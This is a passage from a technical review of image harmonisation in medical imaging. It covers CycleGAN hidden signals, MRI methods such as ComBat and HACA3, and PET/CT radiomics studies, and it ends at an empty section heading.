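In *CycleGAN for virtual stain transfer: Is seeing really believing?* (2022), Vasiljević, Nisar and colleagues examined stain translation more widely. They varied only the normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers passing through the network. In Vasiljević's thesis, *Generative Adversarial Networks in Digital Histopathology* (2022), a glomerulus model trained on real PAS slides had an F1 score of 0.907 on other real PAS slides. On CD68 slides translated to PAS, it scored 0.684 with one type of normalisation and 0.167 with another, although both sets of translations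 looked plausible. Results could also vary between training runs of the same design. For one design that translated PAS to another stain, Sirius Red, the best run scored 0.776 and the worst 0.034.

Vasiljević compared the original images with their round-trip reconstructions using two standard similarity measures, but these ranked the designs differently from the segmentation scores. A separate statistical model, trained on small patches of real slides, also showed that the translated images differed from real ones in ways not obvious by eye. Vasiljević suggests that hidden noise is one cause. The results fit that explanation but do not prove it, since ordinary errors in texture could also make segmentation worse.

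Round trips can still be useful if researchers do not treat a small error as proof of an accurate translation. In *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) translated tissue images back and forth repeatedly, using both well-trained and undertrained staining networks, and trained a classifier on the resulting series. On about 2,100 kidney images, it distinguished the two networks' outputs with 99.8% accuracy. However, this shows that the classifier can recognise the output of a poor network, which is easier than finding a single error made by a good one.

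### A trace of the source in the training data

A translated scan may look as if it came from the target scanner but still contain information that a network can use to identify its source. Islam, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*, using brain MRI from 17 sites. They harmonised single slices to match the appearance of the largest site, using CycleGAN, a diffusion model or histogram matching, then trained classifiers on the harmonised slices to identify the original site. With these three methods, the classifiers were right 87 to 91% of the time on new patients, averaged over sites, compared with about 6% for guessing. Classifiers trained only on the raw slices were right 33 to 45% of the time on the same harmonised images. Harmonisation had therefore changed the cues that identified each site without removing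 them all.

Some of these cues came from the patients and how they were positioned. The outline of the head alone was enough to identify many sites. But after the researchers removed the skull and scalp, classifiers trained on the harmonised slices still clearly outperformed those trained on raw ones. So did classifiers given only a histogram, the number of pixels at each brightness.

These results do not show that CycleGAN had hidden a code in the scans, because the site was just as easy to identify after histogram matching, which has no generator and no round trip. The experiment also used only one slice per person and the researchers' own untuned versions of the three methods. However, an ordinary scanner effect that survives translation can mislead a diagnostic model as much as a hidden signal can, because the model could still learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, even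 though all the scans look alike to a radiologist.

A hidden signal creates a further risk when developers reuse the original labels. If the generator has erased a tumour but encoded its position in faint noise, a segmentation network could in principle learn to outline the missing tumour from that noise. It would score well on other translated images but fail on real scans from the target machine, which do not contain the signal. Developers can detect this failure by testing the network on real scans from the target machine that have been labelled directly.

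### Blocking the hidden signal

Bashkirova and colleagues tried two changes to training. The first adds weak random noise to the translated image before it is translated back, so that *g* cannot rely on a fragile signal. The second adds another discriminator, which receives the original image and its reconstruction in random order and is trained to identify the reconstruction. Unlike the usual discriminator, it compares two images with the same content, which should make traces of the hidden signal easier to detect.

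To measure how much *g* relied on hidden information, they replaced each colour in the generated object maps with the nearest colour used in real ones. This removes faint variations but keeps the visible map. The replacement raised the reconstruction error by 27.4 on their scale for the ordinary CycleGAN, 9.2 for the network trained with noise, and 11.4 for the one with the extra discriminator.

The translations improved much less. The accuracy of the object maps, averaged over object types, rose from 0.226 to 0.240 with noise and to 0.237 with the extra discriminator, while a network trained on matched pairs reached 0.404. Blocking the signal removes one way to satisfy the round-trip loss without translating faithfully, but unpaired training still has no correct translations to learn from.

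Noise can also make training unstable. When Utz and colleagues tried it on nuclei, the average F1 score was 50.3%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points over three repetitions. A denoising network placed before the return generator reached 74.7%, about the same as their frequency filter. Even with the filter, the generated images did not fully match the input masks. Filtering suits this task because *g* can recover the outline of a nucleus without fine detail. It may suit lung CT less well, because fine detail there can be part of the anatomy the round trip is meant to preserve.

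A hidden signal blocked at high frequencies can also move to lower ones. *Image Disentanglement and Uncooperative Re-Entanglement for High-Fidelity Image-to-Image Translation* (2019) reports such low-frequency signals and attributes them to discriminators that had learned to reject unrealistic fine detail. The paper's method updates each network only when that network's input is a real image. The network that reconstructs images therefore never trains on another network's output, and the two cannot develop a shared code.

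Chu and colleagues propose storing the extra information separately, for example in a fourth channel alongside a map's three colour channels. The generator would then be less likely to hide it in the visible image. Another option is to avoid translating the image back to its original domain. Bashkirova and colleagues say the problem does not arise in conditional GANs, such as the paired GAN in the 2018 tumour experiment, but these need paired or labelled data.

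Adding noise to the translated images, or saving them as JPEGs, may disrupt a hidden signal before another model trains on them. Neither step can restore a tumour or nucleus that the generator left out.

### Vulnerability to small changes

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network produce a wrong result. The forged maps are adversarial examples, and Chu and colleagues argue that cycle-consistent training resembles the search for them. The forger adjusts a map until *g* returns a chosen photograph, and training adjusts *f* so that its maps make *g* return the original photograph. Training also adjusts *g*, which becomes more responsive to faint signals. As training continued, forging a map took smaller and smaller changes.

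Harmonisation normally uses *f* and discards *g*. But training also runs the cycle in the other direction, from target to source and back, so *f* can become sensitive to faint signals too. An almost invisible change to a scan, deliberate or accidental, might then visibly change its translation.

In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) found a similar weakness in MRI reconstruction, which turns a scanner's raw measurements into an image, whereas harmonisation changes the appearance of a finished image. They searched for tiny changes to the raw data that would make two widely used networks add a short white line to brain and knee images. The changes reliably produced the line, but were too small to see in a basic reconstruction made without a neural network. Standard measures of image quality could not reliably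 identify the affected images.

They conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause hallucinations in practice. The experiment supports this only weakly, because a deliberate search finds the worst possible change, which random noise may almost never match. Earlier studies also disagree about whether neural networks are less stable than classical reconstruction methods. The result gives no hallucination rate for hospital scans and does not transfer directly to harmonisation networks, which have different inputs and training.

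## Brain MRI of the same people on different scanners

A translated scan can look realistic and convert back almost perfectly even if the network has erased a tumour. A stronger test compares it with a real scan of the same person from the target machine, which travelling subjects make possible. Their brains hardly change between visits, so the real scan is close to the correct answer. Measurements such as the volume of a brain region should also agree across machines after harmonisation. If each machine had scanned different patients, nobody could tell how much of the difference in these measurements should remain.

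Even a travelling subject does not measure the scanner effect exactly, because two scans from the same machine also differ due to hydration, electronic noise and random steps in the measuring software. *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods for magnetic resonance imaging* (Richter, Winzeck and colleagues, 2022) separated this variation from the scanner effect, using 161 scans of 73 healthy volunteers in Cambridge and Turku. It used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of repeated measurements divided by their mean. If the measured volume of a person's ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, varies by 2% on one machine and by 3% across machines, the scanner effect accounts for the extra percentage point, and harmonisation can remove only that point.

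The scans also need to be close together in time. In an earlier study of 20 travelling subjects, up to 14 months passed between scans, so some of the differences could have come from real loss of brain tissue.

### Correcting a difference that is not there

Richter and colleagues found marked scanner effects in diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water through tissue. They tested three versions of ComBat, and all three reduced these effects and made real biological changes easier to detect.

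In the T1 scans, however, they found no significant scanner effect on brain volumes or cortical thickness, probably because both hospitals had used the same T1 settings on 3-tesla Siemens machines. When the researchers applied ComBat anyway, it obscured real biological change in some regions.

Seventeen people had a first T1 scan and returned years later for two more, one on the original machine and one on a different machine. The researchers treated the yearly change measured on the original machine as correct, then checked how closely the change measured across machines agreed with it before and after harmonisation.

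ComBat estimates a shift and a scaling for every scanner, whether or not the scanner has an effect. If the true shift is zero, the estimate still picks up chance differences between the people scanned on each machine, and subtracting it removes some real variation. Researchers should look for a scanner effect before correcting one. But a non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect, and only 23 people in this study had T1 scans on two machines within six months.

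### Six methods and a change of scanner

Scanners from different manufacturers usually differ more than scanners from the same one. Gebre, Senjem and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-scanner harmonization methods for structural MRI may need further work*, studied 113 people scanned on both GE and Siemens machines, and 454 people followed over time as their scans switched from one manufacturer to the other. They tried to make the GE scans match the Siemens ones, then measured cortical thickness with FreeSurfer, a widely used program for measuring brain structures.

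Two of the six methods were versions of ComBat, one of them designed for repeated scans of the same person. The other four changed the images. They were histogram matching, CycleGAN, a conditional GAN trained on paired images, and neural style transfer, which adjusts an image until its textures resemble those of a reference image.

For the 113 people, the researchers measured agreement between machines with the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its basic form this is

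$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where σ<sub>b</sub>² is the variance between people and σ<sub>ε</sub>² is the variance between measurements of the same person. A value of 1 means that all the variation comes from real differences between people.

Agreement improved in some regions. Histogram matching, style transfer and CycleGAN raised the ICC at the frontal pole, the front tip of the brain, from 0.54 to above 0.67. But these scans had already been resampled and fitted to a standard brain template, and the ICC there was 0.72 in the raw scans. The methods may therefore mostly have reversed a loss of agreement caused by the earlier processing.

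ComBat made the overall distributions of thickness match, but it did not raise the ICCs. It applies the same rule to everyone scanned on a machine, so it can correct an average offset but not errors that vary from person to person.

In the 454 people followed over time, changing scanners made the cortex appear to thin too quickly in some places and too slowly in others. CycleGAN and style transfer reduced this error slightly more than ComBat, but none of the methods eliminated it. A doctor comparing scans from before and after the change could still have mistaken a scanner effect for disease.

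The conditional GAN did worst on both groups, although the paired GAN in the 2018 tumour experiment had been more stable than CycleGAN. One possible reason is imperfect alignment between the paired scans. Kim and colleagues point out that a network trained to match pairs voxel by voxel may learn to alter anatomy unless the two scans line up almost perfectly.

### Separating anatomy from contrast

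Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *HACA3*, also got disappointing results from CycleGAN when they tested it on 12 travelling subjects. The translated images looked fine but were barely closer to the real target scans than the untranslated ones. The researchers suspect that CycleGAN shifted anatomical boundaries slightly, which its round-trip penalty does not prevent.

Their own method, HACA3, separates the anatomy in a scan from the appearance the scanner gave it, an approach called disentanglement. To redraw a scan, it combines the anatomy of the source with the appearance of the target. It is trained on ordinary MRI sessions, which usually include several types of scan of the same person, such as T1, T2, proton density and FLAIR. These scans show the same brain with different appearances, so training does not require travelling subjects.

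HACA3 has three encoders, networks that turn an image into a compact description. The anatomy encoder produces a map the same size as the image, in which each pixel has one of five levels. The contrast encoder reduces the overall appearance to two numbers. The third encoder uses two numbers to describe image quality, such as noise and blurring from movement. A decoder creates the new image from the source's anatomy map and the target's contrast numbers.

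To keep contrast out of the anatomy map, training compares small patches. It takes a patch *q* from the map of one scan, perhaps a T1, and a patch *p*<sub>+</sub> from the same place in the map of the same person's FLAIR scan. It also takes *N* patches *p*<sub>−</sub>, some from other places in the maps and some from the original images, which still contain contrast. The loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\,q\cdot p_+}}{e^{\,q\cdot p_+} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\,q\cdot p_-^{(n)}}}$$

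where the dot product measures how similar two patches are. The loss is low when *q* resembles *p*<sub>+</sub> more than it resembles the other patches. Earlier methods tried to make the two maps identical. But the lesions of multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease that damages the brain's white matter, have clearer edges on FLAIR than on T1, so identical maps would misrepresent one of the scans.

When several types of source scan are available, HACA3 averages their anatomy maps, giving more weight to scans that resemble the target in contrast and quality. In one conversion to FLAIR, a clean source FLAIR scan received 77% of the weight. When the source FLAIR scan was noisy, HACA3 took more of the anatomy from the other scans.

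This design limits changes to anatomy in several ways. Much of the training converts one type of scan into another from the same session, so the loss can compare the output voxel by voxel with a real image of the same brain, which is not possible in unpaired CycleGAN training. HACA3's loss also has no discriminator that rewards outputs for matching the target patients. Two contrast numbers are too few to transfer the shape of a tumour from the target scan to the output, and a map with five levels leaves less room for the faint signals that CycleGAN can hide.

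Harmonisation can still change the anatomy in an image. The encoder may give an unfamiliar lesion the same level as healthy tissue, and the decoder sets the brightness of each area based on what it learned from other people's scans. If HACA3 takes less anatomy from a noisy FLAIR scan and more from a T1, a lesion that is faint on the T1 could fade.

Zuo and colleagues trained HACA3 on scans from 21 sites. For the 12 travelling subjects, its output was closer to the real target scans than CycleGAN's. It also beat DeepHarmony on one of two similarity scores, although DeepHarmony had trained on paired scans from those two machines.

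HACA3 also improved measurements in two ageing studies that had followed people for years while the scanners changed. The ICC for cortical grey matter rose from 0.82 to 0.95 in one study and from 0.87 to 0.96 in the other. However, the calculation assumes that everyone's brain changes at the same rate with age, so it counts unusually fast shrinkage as noise, and a method that hid it would also raise the ICC.

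### A simulated shrinking hippocampus

Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements*, tested whether shrinkage remains after harmonisation. They scanned 39 healthy people twice in one session on a single Siemens machine, using two T1 sequences, GRE and MPRAGE. This design leaves out differences between machines, but the two sequences give clearly different contrast, and a brain does not shrink during a session.

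The researchers trained DeepHarmony and ComBat on scans of 12 people and used the other 27 people as the test set. HACA3 had been trained only on other datasets. In the first test, the researchers compared the volumes FreeSurfer measured for 11 brain regions between the two sequences.

The second test imitated a patient whose hospital changes MRI sequence between two visits. The GRE scan represented the first visit. For the second, the researchers used the MPRAGE scan and shrank the hippocampus, a structure important for memory that often shrinks in dementia. They calculated the distortion that would remove a one-voxel layer from its surface, then applied a quarter of that distortion to the image. Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the spread of the values, measures how clearly the shrinkage stood out.

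| Harmonisation | Average difference in volume between sequences | Cohen's *d* for the simulated shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.05% | 2.54 |
| ComBat, trained on 12 other people | 6.23% | 1.90 |
| DeepHarmony | 3.58% | 3.33 |
| HACA3 | 1.47% | 5.69 |
| None needed (MPRAGE at both visits) | – | 6.39 |

With HACA3, the shrinkage was almost as clear as when both visits used the same sequence. With ComBat, it was less clear than without harmonisation, although ComBat also reduced false signs of change in other regions, such as the ventricles.

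When ComBat estimated its correction from the test scans themselves, it removed the shrinkage completely. Every scan without shrinkage was a GRE and every scan with it was an MPRAGE, so ComBat treated the whole average difference as a scanner effect. The trained version avoided this because it had learned the difference between the sequences from unaltered scans of 12 people. A hospital that replaces its scanner halfway through a dementia study faces the same problem.

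Measuring with SynthSeg, a segmentation network trained on artificial images with widely varying contrast, gave much of the benefit without harmonisation. On the original scans, the volumes it measured differed between sequences by an average of 2.3%, less than FreeSurfer's did after DeepHarmony. Lu and colleagues still think harmonisation is necessary, because significant differences remained in eight of the 11 regions.

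The study is not fully independent evidence, because four of its authors helped to develop HACA3. The simulation changed only the size and shape of a healthy structure, without adding unfamiliar tissue. Lu and colleagues write that HACA3 would be unlikely to perform well on brains with tumours or traumatic injuries.

### One man on 116 scanners

Training a network on more scanners is one way to prepare it for unfamiliar scans. In *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners*, Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a new version, HACA3+, on scans of 996 people from 132 scanners at 64 sites, whereas the original was trained on 210 people and 21 scanners. They tested both versions on T1 scans of one healthy man taken on 116 scanners. The table gives the coefficient of variation of each region's volume across those scanners.

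| Region | Original scans | HACA3 | HACA3+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricles | 4.1% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Cerebral grey matter | 5.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Cerebral white matter | 6.2% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Cerebellar grey matter | 4.3% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Cerebellar white matter | 9.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Brainstem | 4.0% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Thalamus | 3.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Caudate | 5.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Putamen | 4.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

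Both versions reduced the variation in every region, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Hays and colleagues suggest that the network's design may have to change before it can benefit from so much more data. The extra training did help on another dataset, of 20 people and six scanners, where HACA3+ output matched the real target scans better.

Scans of one man can show only that a method is consistent, and a network that returned the same average brain for every input would be consistent too. Lu and colleagues' test on 27 people is more informative, because the ICC would fall if a method made everyone's brain look alike. The ICC averaged 0.82 before harmonisation and 0.99 after HACA3.

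If part of the head lies outside one scan, HACA3+ fills the gap only when another scan of the same person shows that part. Otherwise it leaves the gap empty, which avoids inventing anatomy.

### Children and a network trained on adults

Training on many scanners may not help when the patients differ from those in the training set. In *Evaluation of neuroCombat and Deep Learning Harmonization for Multi-Site Magnetic Resonance Neuroimaging*, Scholten, McMaster and colleagues (2026) applied the published HACA3 model, which had been trained only on adults, to scans of 131 people aged 7 to 21. Of these, 63 had been exposed to alcohol before birth. The scans came from a GE machine in Calgary, before and after an upgrade, and from a Siemens machine in Edmonton.

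The researchers measured the volumes of five brain regions on each side of the head. Before harmonisation, seven of these ten volumes differed significantly between sites, after allowing for age, sex, alcohol exposure and head size. HACA3 made the images look more alike, but the same seven volumes still differed. ComBat removed all seven differences, whether applied to the original measurements or to those from HACA3's images.

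This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found HACA3 much better than ComBat. The age of the patients may be one reason. The studies also used different tests. Scholten and colleagues looked for differences between the sites' averages, which ComBat subtracts. Lu and colleagues compared two scans of each person, so their test also counted errors that vary from person to person, which ComBat cannot correct.

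The effect of alcohol exposure is harder to interpret. In the original data, the right superior frontal gyrus, part of the frontal lobe, was significantly smaller in the exposed group (*p* = 0.034), and it remained so after ComBat (*p* = 0.035). The difference was no longer significant after HACA3 (*p* = 0.17), or after HACA3 and ComBat together (*p* = 0.20).

HACA3 could have hidden a real effect of alcohol, but the estimated difference shrank by only 8%, from 837 to 772 in the study's units. Most of the loss of significance must therefore have another cause, such as noisier measurements or the correction for testing many regions. The original result was also only just significant and could have been a false positive. Without travelling subjects, the researchers cannot tell which result is right. Total head volume was smaller in the exposed group whichever method they used, so HACA3 had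 not removed every sign of exposure.

### What happens to lesions

The volunteers in Richter's and Lu's studies were healthy, and so was the man scanned on 116 machines. Kim and colleagues tested their target-free method on travelling subjects from two public datasets and found that it improved brain tissue segmentation for every pair of scanners. They write that it is unclear whether the method preserves lesions, because most of the subjects were healthy. Hays and colleagues could have tested this, since nine of the 14 travelling subjects in one of their datasets had MS, but they scored only whole-image similarity, which a small lesion hardly affects.

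Zuo and colleagues measured lesions by training a segmentation network on FLAIR and T1 scans of ten people with MS from one site, in which experts had outlined the lesions. The network reached a Dice score of 0.593 on other scans from that site but only 0.348 on scans from a second site. After HACA3 converted the second site's scans to look like the first's, the score rose to 0.590. The network could not have scored this well if HACA3 had erased many lesions, so this is good evidence that most survived. However, HACA3 had itself been trained on scans from both sites.

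HACA3 performed poorly in a later test on unfamiliar sites. In *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of scans from three centres with white matter hyperintensities outlined. These are bright spots on FLAIR that often come with age or disease of the small blood vessels. They trained a segmentation network on scans from one centre and tested it on scans from another, for all six combinations. In several combinations, harmonising the test scans with HACA3 made the segmentation substantially worse than leaving them unharmonised, mainly because HACA3 did not reproduce the right FLAIR appearance for centres it had not trained on.

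Avci and colleagues also tested a rival method of their own, DIST-CLIP. It separates anatomy from contrast as HACA3 does, but its contrast code uses the scanner settings stored with each image. Harmonising with DIST-CLIP generally maintained or improved segmentation of the bright spots. On travelling subjects, it made the site harder to identify while barely changing estimates of the person's age. The evidence on brain tumours is weaker because it consists only of example images.

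The two lesion tests are compatible, because HACA3 had already trained on scans from both sites in the test where it helped, but not in the test where it sometimes did harm. A hospital therefore cannot rely on published results for other scanners, and needs to test the method on its own scans with outlined lesions.

### Stable brain metastases

Travelling subjects with cancer are hard to find, because a tumour may grow between scans. As a substitute, Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Development of head-to-head and longitudinal CycleGAN algorithm for MRI harmonization*, searched hospital records for patients with brain metastases (tumours that had spread from elsewhere in the body) who had been scanned three times. The first and third scans came from one machine and the second from another, either Philips or Siemens. If a tumour looked the same on the first and third scans, it had presumably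 not changed by the second, so any apparent change on the second scan was probably a scanner effect.

The researchers used these pairs to train a CycleGAN with an extra loss term. For two scans *a* and *b* of the same patient, from machines A and B, part of this term is

$$\lVert a - G_A(b) \rVert_1$$

where *G*<sub>A</sub> is the generator that gives a scan the appearance of machine A. Like the L1 loss in the tumour experiment, it compares the translated image directly with a real one.

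Two neuroradiologists then compared the first and second scans in 129 cases where the tumour had not changed. The table gives the number of cases in which they correctly judged a feature to be unchanged.

| Feature | Reader 1, original | Reader 1, harmonised | Reader 2, original | Reader 2, harmonised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border | 71 | 88 | 64 | 91 |
| Size | 23 | 38 | 46 | 57 |
| Contrast enhancement | 45 | 61 | 58 | 72 |
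| Internal structure | 97 | 93 | 96 | 113 |

Harmonisation reduced false alarms for almost every feature, and both readers became more confident. False alarms matter because a doctor who believes a tumour has grown may change the treatment. But many false alarms remained, and with harmonised scans the first reader still thought the size had changed in 91 of the 129 cases.

The readers judged as many cases as the training and validation sets contained together (129), while the main test set contained only 20. Hwang and colleagues do not comment on the match, but it suggests that the readers saw images from patients the network had trained on. For a new patient, the generator receives only the second scan, so it cannot copy the tumour from the first, but it may have memorised the first scan of a patient in the training set.

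The 20 test cases show a smaller benefit, but the evidence is cleaner. The readers outlined the tumours on both scans, and the overlap between each reader's outlines rose from a Dice score of 0.67 to 0.73 for one reader and from 0.66 to 0.71 for the other.

These cases can't show whether harmonisation hides tumour growth, because a network that made every follow-up scan look stable would score perfectly on them. Hwang and colleagues therefore collected 17 more cases in which the tumour had visibly grown or shrunk. On these, Pix2Pix, a paired GAN included for comparison, matched the contrast of the first scans best in most brain regions. They think it did so partly by smoothing away fine detail and making growing tumours look more like they had on the first scan.

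With their own network, the number of cases that readers judged to have changed did not differ significantly between original and harmonised scans. But 17 cases are too few to rule out a serious problem. If harmonisation had hidden the change in five cases and revealed no change that readers had missed on the original scans, an exact version of the test would still have given a non-significant *p* = 0.06.

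## PET and CT, where pixel values are measurements

The pixel values in CT and positron emission tomography (PET) images are physical measurements, unlike those in ordinary MRI scans, so a translated image can look right to a radiologist and still contain wrong values.

A CT value in Hounsfield units (HU) expresses how strongly tissue weakens X-rays compared with water:

$$\text{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}}}$$

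where μ measures how quickly the beam weakens as it passes through the tissue. For a PET scan, the patient receives an injection of a radioactive tracer, usually a form of sugar that many tumours absorb in large amounts. The standardised uptake value (SUV) compares the tracer in a piece of tissue with the amount injected:

$$\text{SUV} = \frac{\text{radioactivity per gram of tissue}}{\text{injected radioactivity} \,/\, \text{body weight in grams}}$$

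A value of 1 means the tissue holds as much tracer as it would if the tracer had spread evenly through the body. Doctors often compare these values before and after treatment. If translation lowers a tumour's value from 5 to 4 on the second scan, the treatment appears to be working, and nothing in the image looks wrong.

Radiomics turns a region of an image, usually a tumour, into dozens or hundreds of numbers that describe its brightness, texture and shape. A statistical model then uses these numbers to predict something about the patient, such as whether the cancer will spread.

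### The right percentage from the wrong voxels

Zhang, Angelini and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Quantification of Percent Emphysema on CT via Domain Attention*, argue that differences between CT scanners can be too subtle for image translation to detect but still change the usual emphysema measure, the share of lung voxels below −950 HU. The large improvement in the American lung screening trial is consistent with this, because hard and soft kernels produce obvious differences in noise.

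In that project, Krishnan and colleagues added a loss term that penalises changes in the average HU of each tissue. This helps stop the network from swapping light and dark tissue, but a correct average does not guarantee a correct emphysema measurement. Suppose the voxel values in two lung images are normally distributed around the same average, −870 HU. Fewer than 1% of voxels fall below −950 HU in an image with a standard deviation of 30 HU, compared with about 16% in one with a standard deviation of 80 HU.

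The measurement can also be right when individual voxels are wrong. Krishnan and colleagues compared translated images with real target images reconstructed from the same raw data. For one pair of Philips kernels, translation barely reduced the typical voxel error in the lung, from 37.8 to 37.0 HU, but it reduced the typical error in the emphysema share from 15.8 to 2.8 percentage points. The share depends on how many voxels fall below the threshold, not on which ones. A translation could therefore give the right share but mark the wrong parts of the lung as emphysema, which would matter to researchers who classify emphysema by its pattern. For the Philips pairs, simple histogram matching reduced the voxel error in the lung more than the network did.

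### A PET study in five hospitals

Haberl, Spielvogel and colleagues (2024), in *Multicenter PET image harmonization using generative adversarial networks*, trained a separate CycleGAN on each of two groups of patients. The first group had lung cancer, with 168 scanned on a Siemens machine in Tübingen and 97 on a GE machine in Budapest. The second group was 197 people with head and neck cancer, scanned on GE machines at three hospitals in Québec. The researchers treated two of these hospitals as one site because they used the same scanner model and protocol. The CycleGANs processed three-dimensional blocks instead of single slices, to keep neighbouring slices consistent.

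Nobody in the study had a scan at two sites, so there was no correct output to compare with the translated scans. The researchers instead compared each translated scan with its original, using structural similarity (SSIM), a score that reaches 1 when two images are identical. SSIM was at least 0.83 for the whole body and at least 0.78 in each organ they checked. This suggests that the network had not rearranged the anatomy, but it can't show that the new uptake values were correct, because a network that returned every scan unchanged would have scored 1.

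They also measured 93 radiomic features in healthy liver tissue from 50 patients in Tübingen and 50 in Budapest, and calculated how much the two hospitals' distributions overlapped. For texture features, translation raised the overlap by 16 to 32 percentage points, depending on the type of feature and the direction of translation. For features that describe only the uptake values, the overlap rose by 17 points when Tübingen's scans were translated, but by a non-significant 5 points in the other direction. The network therefore matched texture more reliably than uptake values. Complete overlap may not be the right goal, because the hospitals had scanned different people.

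The researchers tested whether harmonisation helped predict which of the 197 patients in the Québec group would develop distant metastases, as 30 did. They fed features of each patient's largest tumour into a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a patient who developed metastases higher than one who did not, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

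| Harmonisation | AUC, one hospital as target | AUC, the other two as target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| ComBat | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| CycleGAN | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| CycleGAN, then ComBat | 0.71 | 0.74 |

CycleGAN's improvement was statistically significant and ComBat's was not. However, these figures come from 100 random splits of the same 197 patients. Each test set had 40 patients, of whom only about six developed metastases. Repeating the split does not add patients, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

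Each split also put patients from all three hospitals in both the training and test sets, so the experiment did not test whether a model trained at some hospitals would work at an unseen one, which is the main reason for harmonising. Haberl and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their results too optimistic. They also acknowledge that the comparison was unfavourable to ComBat, which needs about 20 to 30 patients for each scanner and protocol and assumes that the sites have similar patients. The share of patients who developed metastases ranged from 5% at one hospital to 27% at another.

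CycleGAN changed the scans most where uptake was high, mainly in the brain and the tumours. The radiomic features came from those tumours, so the predictions improved because the tumours' appearance had changed. Without a second scan of the same patient, nobody can tell whether the network removed a scanner effect or made the tumours look more like those of the target hospital's patients.

The network produced visible artefacts in 11 of the 197 head and neck scans, in the noisy slices at the edge of the scan. It also produced artefacts in the chest on one of the 265 lung cancer scans. Haberl and colleagues link the failures to differences in the field of view, because scans did not all cover the same part of the head. They warn that such artefacts may distort uptake values and that a doctor needs to inspect the images.

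Kaiser and colleagues recommend a blinded visual review and a comparison of a reference value, such as the liver's uptake, before and after translation. A change in the liver value would be a clear warning, although a stable value would not prove that the tumour's value is right. The Québec scans, which had most of the artefacts, covered only the head and neck, so the liver check was not possible for them.

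### A GAN and ComBat on a printed liver

A phantom is a test object that stands in for a patient. Its contents are known and do not change, so differences between its scans come from the equipment. In *Harmonizing CT scanner acquisition variability in an anthropomorphic phantom*, Mali, Mohammadian Rad and colleagues (2025) used a phantom made by printing a patient's CT scan in iodine ink on stacked sheets of paper. Its liver contains normal tissue, cysts, a haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) and a metastasis from colon cancer.

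All the scans came from one Siemens machine, so the study tested differences between reconstruction settings, not between scanners. The researchers used eight combinations of algorithm, kernel and slice thickness, with 30 images for each. They chose one combination as the target and trained a paired GAN to convert images from each of the other seven to match it. They also applied ComBat to 93 radiomic features, taken from either the original images or the GAN's output.

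To measure agreement with the target, they used the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

where ρ is the ordinary correlation between two sets of measurements, and the μ's and σ's are their means and standard deviations. Doubling every measurement in one set would leave ρ unchanged but lower the CCC, which reaches 1 only if the values are identical. The researchers called a feature reproducible if its CCC was at least 0.95, and stable if a statistical test found no significant difference from the target. Finally, they trained a classifier to identify the tissue from the features.

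| Method | Average CCC | Reproducible features | Stable features | AUC for tissue type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 68.6% | 94.9% | 0.79 |
| GAN | 0.91 | 74.3% | 90.9% | 0.77 |
| ComBat | 0.99 | 94.3% | 100% | 0.91 |
| GAN, then ComBat | 0.99 | 94.3% | 100% | 0.92 |

ComBat did much better than the GAN on every measure. The GAN increased the number of reproducible features but reduced the number of stable ones, and its images were blurrier than the target images. It also lowered the AUC slightly, but not significantly. Using both methods was slightly better than using ComBat alone, but this difference was not significant either.

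But ComBat had an advantage that it would not have in a clinic. The researchers applied it separately to each type of tissue, so it used the information that the classifier was supposed to predict. Aligning all the cysts with the target's cysts, and all the metastases with the target's metastases, makes the groups easier to separate. Doing this for a real patient would require already knowing the diagnosis. The stability test also favours ComBat, because the test mainly detects average differences between settings.

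GANs did better in a study of real patients. In *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques*, Yadav, Welland and colleagues (2025) took the raw data from 100 low-dose chest CT scans, all from one Siemens scanner model. They added noise to imitate 25% and 10% of the original dose, then reconstructed each version with a smooth, a medium and a sharp kernel. The full-dose image with the medium kernel was the target.

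The study compared GANs with ordinary convolutional networks trained only on the L1 loss. The best ordinary network produced images closer to the target, with an average SSIM of 0.83, against 0.77 for the best GAN and 0.59 without harmonisation. But the best GAN did better than the ordinary networks on the texture features, raising the average CCC from 0.50 to 0.97.

The losses may explain the difference. L1 loss encourages smoothing, which removes the fine grain that texture features measure. The GAN's discriminator rewards grain typical of the target, but that grain need not be correct at each point. A high CCC for texture therefore does not show that the texture comes from the patient.

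The GANs also had more to correct than in Mali's study, where the features already agreed fairly well. Yadav and colleagues included extreme cases, such as 10% of an already low dose, which hospitals do not use. They did not test ComBat or check whether the features predicted disease. Harmonisation could also worsen images that needed little correction. On full-dose images with the sharp kernel, the texture features already agreed well with the target, but agreement became poor after a traditional noise-removal method was applied.

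### One phantom on 13 scanners

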